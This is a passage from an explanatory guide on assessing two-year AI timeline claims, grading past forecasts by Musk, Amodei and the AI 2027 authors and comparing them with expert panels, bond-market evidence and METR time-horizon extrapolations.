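That trust shouldn't automatically extend to forecasts of an intelligence explosion, because the essay didn't predict one. Kokotajlo had written that AI would not be raising economic growth by 2026. He showed that he could foresee the next few steps of a technology that was already improving. When Collier asked how much his record should raise her confidence in him, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." *AI 2027* covers fewer years, but he told her that it contains more technological change, which makes it harder to get right.

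### Musk and Clifford

Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars are the best-known failures in the table. Tesla began a small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, more than seven years after his first deadline, with an employee in each car to supervise. The technology was possible, since another company, Waymo, had been carrying the public without drivers in Phoenix since 2020. Musk was wrong even though he had better information about Tesla than any outsider.

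His forecasts about intelligence have slipped much less. In 2020 he predicted 2025, and by February 2026 he thought human-level AI could arrive that year, Fortune reported. Nobody has defined "smarter than any person" precisely enough to settle the matter, but even Amodei, who is optimistic about AI, said early in 2026 that the world clearly did not yet have AI of that kind, so the 2020 forecast was wrong. It may still turn out to have been closer than the view of most experts at the time, who expected to wait decades.

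Clifford's case is different because newspapers changed his forecast. In June 2023, while advising British prime minister Rishi Sunak on AI, he gave a television interview. Newspapers ran headlines saying that AI could kill many people within two years. Clifford had said that the models he expected in two years could make biological or cyber attacks that deadly possible. He had also called two years the most aggressive end of the range of expert opinion, and he later complained that the headlines had lost the nuance.

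No such attack had happened by June 2025. But Clifford was talking about what AI would make possible, and he may have been right about that. In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's models were approaching the point where an unskilled person could use them for dangerous work that normally takes a doctorate in virology. Two months later Anthropic released a model with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that possibility. Nobody can test the claim properly without letting someone try to make a weapon, and if the safeguards work, the absence of an attack is weak evidence that the danger was small.

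### Amodei's conversation and code forecasts

In August 2023 Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that in two or three years a person might talk to an AI for an hour and find it much like a generally well-educated human. When they spoke again early in 2026, in the podcast's *Dario Amodei*, Patel told him that he had been right. Patel was still dissatisfied, because he had assumed that such an AI could also do a large part of office work, which Amodei's forecast had not included.

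It isn't quite fair to say, as some critics do, that Amodei has been two or three years away from AGI ever since. His later forecasts were about AI that can do the work of a Nobel prize winner, which is much harder than holding a good conversation. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he expected that in "two years, three years, maybe four", with 70–80% confidence. Early in 2026 he had a hunch, at about 50%, that it would take one to three years. Both answers point to roughly 2027 to 2029, so the date had not slipped. However, also in March 2025, his company told the White House to expect such AI in late 2026 or early 2027, so any grade for Amodei depends on which of that month's forecasts is used.

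His forecasts about code are easier to grade, though still harder than they look. On 10 March 2025, he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code, saying "I think we'll be there in three to six months". Six months later, this was plainly not true of the whole software industry, as ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* reported. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F.

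Amodei replied that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of its customers, then added that he meant many teams, not all. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written in the autumn of 2025, estimated that AI wrote closer to 50% of the code that employees had added to the company's shared programs, and a higher share if single-use scripts were included. It predicted that Anthropic would reach 90% after 9 to 15 months, compared with the six months Amodei had allowed.

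By March 2026 the forecast looked better. The blogger John Gruber had saved the quotation, expecting to laugh at it a year later. Instead, in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), he guessed that AI was now generating at least 90% of all new lines of code, and he called Amodei's remarks "too facile" rather than simply wrong. He had no measurements to support his guess.

The forecast mattered less than it seemed to. Amodei now calls the share of lines written by AI "a very weak criterion". Patel pointed out that compilers, which turn a programmer's text into machine instructions, have long written all the final code without replacing programmers. AI also makes it easy to produce code that hardly anyone needs. Early in 2026 Amodei thought that coding models were speeding up his company's work by only 15–20% overall. His forecast for a year out was only that we "may" be in a world where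 AI writes "essentially all of the code", which no outcome could contradict.

### How the authors of *AI 2027* marked their own work

*AI 2027* contains many more dated predictions than any interview. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. For each measurable prediction they estimated a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. They then combined the estimates, grouped by category, and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised this to about 75%, and in August their group gave a range of 70–90%.

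At 75% of the predicted pace, an event 24 months away in the scenario would take 32 months, and at 65% it would take about 37. An error that sounds small can therefore delay an event well past a two-year deadline.

The overall figure hides large differences:

- **Programming tests.** The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It reached 74.5%.
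- **Revenue.** OpenAI was earning at a rate of about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- **Company value.** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025. In the scenario, the leading company passed that value in June.
- **Speed-up of AI research.** This was far behind, at 17% of the predicted pace.

The result also depends on the averaging method. If each prediction counts equally, instead of each category, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this a worse guide, but it would have been defensible. The result for the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, similarly depends on the baseline. The time horizon was growing at 104% of the expected pace when measured against a typical result of the group's original model, but at 66% when measured against the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

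The newsletter Second Thoughts called the speed-up of AI research the most important part of the forecast, because the whole story of 2027 depends on it. It said the 65% mostly reflected other things, such as test scores and data centres. Kokotajlo replied that the 17% was low mainly because the group now thought AI had been helping researchers less in April 2025 than it believed when it wrote the scenario. The help had grown about as fast as expected, but from a lower level.

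His explanation is reasonable, but it shows that the measure is weak, because nobody observes this speed-up directly and the graders can change the result by revising their estimate of where it began. In November the group went further, and on its reading of METR's study of Anthropic, the speed-up is now five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario's worst result had become one of its best in nine months. AI research may have changed very quickly, these estimates may be too uncertain to grade a forecast with, or both.

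Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, though they published a spreadsheet so that others can check the grades. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace, but some of these are easy to satisfy. For example, the scenario predicted that AI agents in mid-2025 would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. The predictions for mid-2026 did worse. The scenario had China's government bringing the country's AI companies into one national effort by then, but Lifland and Kokotajlo see no sign of this.

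A reader of Second Thoughts raised a more basic objection, that *AI 2027* is two stories. In the first, which runs until early 2027, AI improves quickly but life goes on as usual. In the second, AI takes over AI research and, soon afterwards, most office work. A good score for 2025 and 2026 supports the first story, which many sceptics would also accept. Lifland thinks that people who look carefully will find evidence to separate the two sides before the intelligence explosion, but he worries that it won't be obvious enough to change many minds.

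### Later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later since April 2025. The table gives its median dates for AGI, by which it means TED-AI, taken from the group's own history of its forecasts and its later updates. The April 2026 figures are approximate because the group said only that it had moved its dates earlier by about a year and a half.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
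|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range for the whole group) | Same range |

In 2025 the group moved its forecasts to later dates for several reasons. Lifland corrected mistakes in the group's first model and took account of a METR study in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI than without it. Kokotajlo thought events were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. In December 2025 the group published a new model, and it based the January dates on that model and its members' own adjustments.

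By April 2026, newer AI models were completing longer programming tasks than AI Futures Project had expected. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also cut the time horizon he considered necessary from three years to one, because a new model from Anthropic had impressed him. The group's forecast changed little in August. In November, after the METR study, the group decided that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

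On one reading, the forecasters behaved as they should. They published each change with their reasons, even when it made their most famous work look mistaken. They had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they think METR found, so seeing it should have changed their minds a lot.

Kokotajlo's longer record also counts in his favor. In November 2020 he gave a 50% chance that the point of no return would come by 2030. Since then his median date, whether for that or for AGI, has stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030. The time remaining has shrunk from about ten years to one or two, so he hasn't kept predicting the change the same number of years ahead. Lifland's forecast has changed far more. His median in 2021 was 2060, which now looks much too late, and most of his revisions since then have corrected that.

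The other reading is that the group's method cannot support a date as exact as 2027. A result that unlikely usually means something is wrong with the model, and the group could not say with any confidence what it was. Some of the model's most important inputs are personal judgements, such as the time horizon that AI needs. In August, Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because three ways of estimating when an Automated Coder would arrive gave nearly the same answer. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the forecasts moved sharply three months later.

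Forecasters who expect to move a date earlier next month should move it now, so an outsider shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next change. Kokotajlo's date moved later four times in a row between February 2025 and January 2026, and then earlier three times in a row. Seven changes are too few to be sure, but if the pattern is more than chance, he was changing his mind too slowly each time rather than overreacting to new results.

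Both readings seem partly right. The group is honest and responds to evidence, but its dates are unstable. Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later in nine months, then moved back by a similar amount in the next ten. Each move was longer than the two-year window itself. It would be unwise to plan as if the November date were final, or to assume that the next revision will make it later.

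### Who gains from a short deadline

The leaders of AI companies benefit when people believe that their product will soon change the world, because that belief helps them raise money, hire talented people and get access to governments. After checking Amodei's claim about code, the Redwood Research author concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in his offhand remarks, especially where he has a reason to exaggerate. The author was most worried that Amodei hadn't clearly admitted the mistake.

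Insiders know some things that other people don't, because they use models months before the public can, but this advantage is smaller than it sounds. Musk had inside knowledge of Tesla, and his forecasts about the company were still wrong. In 2025, an Anthropic employee told a conference that AI was writing 90% of the company's code. A Redwood Research author talked to other employees and thought this was false.

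Company leaders' spending is a better guide to their beliefs than their interviews. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic didn't buy as much computing power as it could if it expected a "country of geniuses" so soon. Amodei answered that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how quickly customers would pay for it. He said Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought enough computing power for $1 trillion of annual revenue and earned only $800 billion. With his own company at risk, he planned for the possibility that the economic effects would come a year or more late. That fits what he says about how AI spreads through the economy, but it is more cautious than his headline predictions.

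Campaigners have the opposite interest, since alarm brings them attention and donations. The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI development, and an early date makes that sound more urgent. Yet it spent most of 2025 moving its dates later, which gave newspapers a chance to mock it. Redwood Research's author also has reasons to warn people, and put the chance that AI takes over the world within ten years at about 20%, but gave Anthropic's forecast for early 2027 only a 6% chance.

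Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because, according to *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth by refusing. (OpenAI later said that former employees could keep their shares.) His refusal is good evidence that he means what he says, but it is no evidence that his dates are right, since William Miller was also sincere and his dates were wrong.

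People who have changed sides can be useful sources. The journalist Dylan Matthews criticised the effective altruism movement in 2015 for worrying about AI that did not exist. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, says he was badly wrong and now has far more trust in the people he criticised. One of his examples is a 2024 forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that companies would invest $520 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026. When Matthews wrote, they were on course to invest $650–700 billion. Matthews isn't neutral, because he works for a grant-maker that funds research on AI risk. But he also mentions earlier futurists whose forecasts went badly wrong, and he still doubts that economic growth of 30% a year is the most likely outcome.

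A reader can judge a forecaster's record without knowing their motives by finding the original wording, checking whether it contained a date and a probability, and looking for a page where the forecaster lists their own mistakes. Lifland and Kokotajlo have such a page, but no one has shown that Amodei or Musk has one.

More forecasts can be checked soon. In February 2024, Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving within three years, or by February 2027. If it doesn't arrive by then, that would count only slightly against him. Anthropic's official forecast, due by July 2027, is a stronger test. Redwood Research derived a timeline from it in which AI should be doing virtually all of Anthropic's research engineering by December 2026, and Anthropic's employees can already tell whether it is.

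## Compare the claim with expert panels, surveys and markets

Many of the people who make two-year claims work on AI or close to it, and they read one another's forecasts. Larger groups of experts and practised forecasters expect AI to take much longer to transform society. But their forecasts predate the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast in November 2026, and such groups have underestimated AI several times.

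### What the larger groups expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers about AI roughly once a month. The panel also includes superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public responded.

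The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which were collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. AGI here means an AI system on sale that does better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the professionals. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The table shows when the panel expected this agreement, if it comes at all, beside the forecasts of two other groups.

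| Group | Date of forecast | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 50% by 2047 |
| Metaculus users | About 2025 | One AI system passes a demanding conversation test, handles robotic tasks and does well on tests of knowledge | 50% by about 2030 |

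All four medians fall after December 2028. The experts' 25% chance by 2039 is conditional on the agreement coming before 2100, so their overall chance for 2039 is nearer 20%.

The researchers' figures are the oldest. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described this survey as the most recent large one, though the researchers had answered it more than two years earlier. The researchers already put the chance at 10% by 2027, a figure people omit when they quote only the 2047 median.

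The panel also forecast AI's effect on society, using the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale for the importance of technologies. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave AI a 24% chance of being at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of being at level 10. If the yearly chance of reaching level 9 or higher were constant, that combined 35% would imply about a 6% chance in any two-year period. Most of the panel probably expects the largest effects in the 2030s, so its estimate for the window ending in December 2028 is likely to be lower.

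These opinions are changing slowly. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

A later round, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered disasters. The experts imagined that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. Even then, the median expert gave only a 1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by that year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The experts also gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. So they thought some government action was quite possible within the two-year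 window, though restricting one release is a much smaller step than a pause.

The first report on the panel appeared to say that experts gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a figure that has been widely repeated. But *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the question asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate would still answer 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute later corrected its wording, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

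### How these groups have done on AI

The best test of superforecasters on AI so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but that both had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

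Their largest error concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models also scored well above the forecasts on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that the superforecasters were again less accurate than the experts.

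A single surprise of this size proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, but several in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. The participants also expected climate technology to improve faster than it did, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

AI researchers have a similar record. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 of them when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, and repeated the survey in 2022. Alexander graded both surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By 2023, the 2016 group had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, which looks impressive. The 2022 group was too late on all nine milestones that AI had reached by then. It had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so soon, and some had already happened when the survey went out. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT met five fairly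 everyday milestones, such as writing a school history essay, that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that many researchers were not really calculating. They may have picked a number of years that sounded right for a problem of that difficulty, then picked much the same number six years later. Between the two surveys, the median date for a milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if researchers had given the same number of years both times, and not at all if they had kept to the same date.

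AI has since advanced in mathematics faster than even the revised forecasts predicted. The 2016 group expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals by 2066, and the 2022 group moved this to 2037. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in late summer 2025 the LEAP experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, about fourteen months after the survey.

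The panel's forecasts of the time horizon went out of date even faster. In April 2026, the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time would take a skilled person about 1.5 hours. The panel expected that time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

Forecasters also misjudged how soon AI would rival them at their own work. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) contrasted two guesses about when AI would catch up with superforecasters, who still had a modest lead. Nate Silver thought it would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen thought one or two. By July 2026, the best AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on the benchmark that the three researchers run. That comparison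 relies on superforecasts from 2024, but a newer contest had a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems that summer by a margin far too small to rule out luck.

Metaculus has done better than these examples might suggest. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 of its yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts were more accurate than Laplace's rule on both the AI questions and the others, but the advantage was smaller for AI (0.88 points against 1.25), possibly because the AI questions were harder.

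### Slow on benchmarks, but perhaps not on society

Superforecasters mostly earned their reputations on questions about politics and world affairs with deadlines of a year or less, such as whether a president would leave office or two countries would sign a treaty. Very little changes in most months, so a good forecaster starts from the present situation or a base rate and adjusts only a little for each piece of news. This method falls behind when a quantity keeps doubling. Suppose that AI could complete one-hour tasks ten months ago and can complete four-hour tasks now. A forecaster who expects another three-hour gain over the next ten months will predict seven-hour tasks, but if the length quadruples again, it will reach sixteen hours.

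The same habit usually works because it keeps forecasters from being misled by most exciting stories. It would also have helped them judge predictions about driverless cars.

The two-year claim is about society, where the panels' record is less damning. A model can pass a mathematics test as soon as its maker runs it, but AI takes time to spread through the economy. Researchers in 2016 were too early about two tasks that are closer to ordinary work than an olympiad is. They expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021 and to do telephone banking as well as human staff by 2022, but by Alexander's grading it could do neither in 2023.

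People who foresaw AI's abilities have also been worse at predicting its effects, as Kokotajlo was in his 2021 essay. Nardo argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) that many methods that work for forecasting technical progress either cannot be applied to politics or give the wrong answer there.

A reader can therefore move the panels' dates for AI's abilities much earlier without moving their dates for social change as much. The panels' forecasts deserve more weight on the December 2028 question than on when a company will have an SAR. But if the experts expected little change by 2028 mainly because they thought capable AI was decades away, part of their reason has weakened since they answered.

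### What interest rates can show

Bond markets offer another view, from people with money at stake. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that if investors expected AI to transform the world soon, long-term real interest rates would rise. A real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. Their reasoning covers both good and bad outcomes:

1. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and more reason to borrow and spend.
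2. People who expect to be dead in ten years also have less reason to save.
3. In either case fewer people want to lend, so borrowers must offer a higher rate.

Greater uncertainty pushes real interest rates down instead, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome that they will survive. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) report in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that Chow and colleagues also compared countries and found that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth.

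A simple calculation shows how strong the effect should be. Suppose a bond will pay $100, adjusted for inflation, in ten years. If investors think there is a 50% chance that the money will be worthless to them by then, because they will be either dead or too rich to need it, they should pay only half as much for the bond as they otherwise would. At half the price, the bond's return is about seven percentage points higher each year.

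| Chance that the money will be worthless in ten years | Extra real interest per year |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points |
| 20% | 2.3 points |
| 50% | 7.3 points |

At the end of 2025, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid a little under 2% a year. They paid about the same in the mid-2000s, when hardly any investors were thinking about AI. If today's rate reflected a 50% chance that AI will soon transform society, investors would have to be willing to lose about 5% a year in a world without AI. The US Treasury publishes these rates every working day, so anyone can repeat the calculation with the latest figure.

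Andrews and Farboodi looked instead at how interest rates respond to news. They tracked rates on US government bonds from six weeks before to six weeks after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Rates should have risen if the releases made investors expect a transformation sooner, but they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks.

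The economists then divided the releases into 17 around which the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier and 13 around which it moved later. Rates fell clearly only around the first group. The result held when they removed any single release, and they found a similar fall when they controlled for other economic news. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, however, the overall fall was statistically significant in a window of three weeks on each side of a release, but not over the full twelve weeks.

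Nobody is sure what the fall means. In the economists' simplest model, the average release either lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. On the first reading, 30 releases in three years would have lowered expected annual growth by about 1.5 points. It is hard to believe that improvements in AI made investors so pessimistic about growth, so other explanations deserve attention.

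One explanation is that AI may enrich shareholders while making most other people poorer or more anxious, so these people want safe bonds. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes such a model, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung and Paron, gives another explanation. Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make the government's debts easier to repay, so lenders might accept a lower rate. If either explanation is right, low rates are much weaker evidence against fast growth than Chow and colleagues suggest.

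Bond investors may also not be following AI closely enough. Stock investors made a similar mistake with COVID-19. American share prices reached a record on 19 February 2020, when the Chinese city of Wuhan was already in lockdown, and then fell by a third in less than five weeks.

Even attentive investors may not be able to bet usefully on a catastrophe, because they could not collect their winnings after extinction. Investors who expect abundance have little need for the extra money. The usual answer is that an investor can profit earlier, by betting against long-term bonds now and closing the bet when everyone else becomes worried. But this works only if the others notice in time, and an investor who is two years early may run out of money first. Pension funds and central banks, which own a large share of these bonds, mostly hold them for reasons unrelated to AI forecasts.

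Interest rates are fairly good evidence that investors as a whole do not give a 50% chance to AI causing extinction or boundless wealth within ten years. But rates can't be used to tell whether investors give these outcomes a 10% chance or ignore them, because the difference would be only about one percentage point. The real rate on ten-year US bonds rose by more than twice that much in 2022, mainly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation.

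## Work through how the date was calculated

Surveys and bond prices show what people expect, but not how they reached those expectations. The AI Futures Project publishes its calculations, so readers can change the inputs and see how far the date moves. Most of its methods extend a trend. The easiest trend to follow is the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete.

### Two measures of progress

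METR estimates a model's time horizon as follows:

1. It pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take.
2. The AI model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs, and finds the length at which the chance is 50%.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon is measured by how long tasks take a person, and AI is usually several times faster when it succeeds. GPT-5's chance of success also varied from task to task. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

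In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By early 2026, according to *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months.

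The same essay predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error. They could do this only while it was a small part of their budgets. Four months and seven months are therefore both reasonable doubling times to try.

The present value is harder to establish because, as METR (2026) noted in January, even its enlarged test set had few tasks hard enough for the newest models. In May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tests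 include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Sixteen hours is a cautious starting point for a calculation. Anyone who trusts a higher figure can subtract one doubling time for each doubling above 16 hours.

The other common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into one number. Epoch AI's newsletter reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with about 8 a year before the rise sped up in 2024. In the AI Futures Project's model, each extra point corresponds to the same percentage increase in computing power or software efficiency, so a straight line on the index represents exponential growth.

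METR's study of Anthropic used the company's own version of the index. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year until around October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口*.

Neither measure shows directly whether AI can replace a researcher. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest index scores, on Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

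### Extending the line

If the time horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time it takes to reach a target is:

> time needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current)

The logarithm is the number of doublings. A person works about 2,000 hours in a year, which is 125 times 16 hours, or almost exactly seven doublings. A month of work, 167 hours, takes only 3.4 doublings.

| Target | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
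|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 14 months (early 2028) | 24 months (end of 2028) |
| One year of work | 28 months (spring 2029) | 49 months (early 2031) |

The dates assume that the horizon is 16 hours in December 2026. If it already reached 16 hours in May, each date comes seven months sooner, and the 28-month calculation ends in September 2028 instead of spring 2029. So under the same trend, AI that completes a year's work can arrive within the two-year window or well outside it.

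Errors in the measurements matter less than these choices. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster pace. The error could be more serious if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because that could bias the doubling time itself. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

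Equal multiples of task length may not be equally difficult, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth was easier because AI was moving through this range. Outside it, each doubling in length adds about the same difficulty, which supports using the formula for longer tasks. But a work-year is far beyond the lengths that METR has been able to measure well.

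A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained and a computer can usually check the result. The people METR times are also new to the project, so their speed is closer to a new employee's than to a longtime employee's. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could do a professional's normal day of work.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data on AI's performance in real work inside OpenAI and Google. Extending the trend with ECI scores gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best AI on 1 September 2026. Naam finds that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Going from 12 minutes to a work-year takes 13.3 doublings, which would last until early 2031 at four months each.

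Naam answers several objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies and that some of the tasks in the data may have been impossible. Impossible tasks would lower any worker's success rate, so 12 minutes may well be too low. Still, the gap is too large to treat METR's hours as hours of ordinary research.

### Curves that reach infinity

So far the doubling time has been constant. Many forecasters expect it to shrink, partly because AI will speed up the research that improves AI. Suppose that the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all future doublings is then:

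> 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point. On this curve, AI passes every possible target by April 2030.

*AI 2027* relied partly on a curve like this. Its *Timelines Forecast* extended METR's trend to predict when AI would do a company's programming 30 times as fast as its best engineer. In 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the calculation. One of its main complaints was that an accelerating curve gives an early date almost regardless of how capable AI is now. The formula confirms this. The table shows how long AI would take to reach a horizon of one work-year from different starting points, if the next doubling takes four months.

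| Horizon today | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 28 months | 21 months |
| 1 hour | 44 months | 27 months |
| 1 minute | 67 months | 33 months |
| 1 second | 91 months | 36 months |

The accelerating curve puts AI that could only do one-second tasks about 16 months behind AI that could do two days of work, which is hard to believe. The forecast depends mostly on the 10%, when it should depend heavily on what AI can already do.

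The past data gave little support for such a curve when *AI 2027* came out. METR had compared several curves using models released up to March 2025, and steady exponential growth fitted much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date. The doubling time has fallen since then, but a one-time increase in the growth rate, when companies began spending heavily on reinforcement learning, could also explain that.

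The forecast's authors replied that steady exponential growth is much more common in general, but that the time horizon is a special case. They illustrated it with two straight lines. A person starts a task with little to show and improves steadily, while AI starts with a better first attempt but improves more slowly. The horizon is the point where the person overtakes it:

> horizon = AI's head start ÷ (person's rate of improvement − AI's rate)

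Suppose AI has a head start of 10 points and the person gains 5 points an hour. If AI gains 4 points an hour, the person catches up after 10 hours. If AI gains 4.5, catching up takes 20 hours, and if it gains 4.9, 100 hours. If AI also gains 5 points an hour, the person never catches up and the horizon is infinite. A small improvement in AI can therefore greatly lengthen the horizon. The authors also defended publishing an imperfect model because it lets others see and criticise the reasoning.

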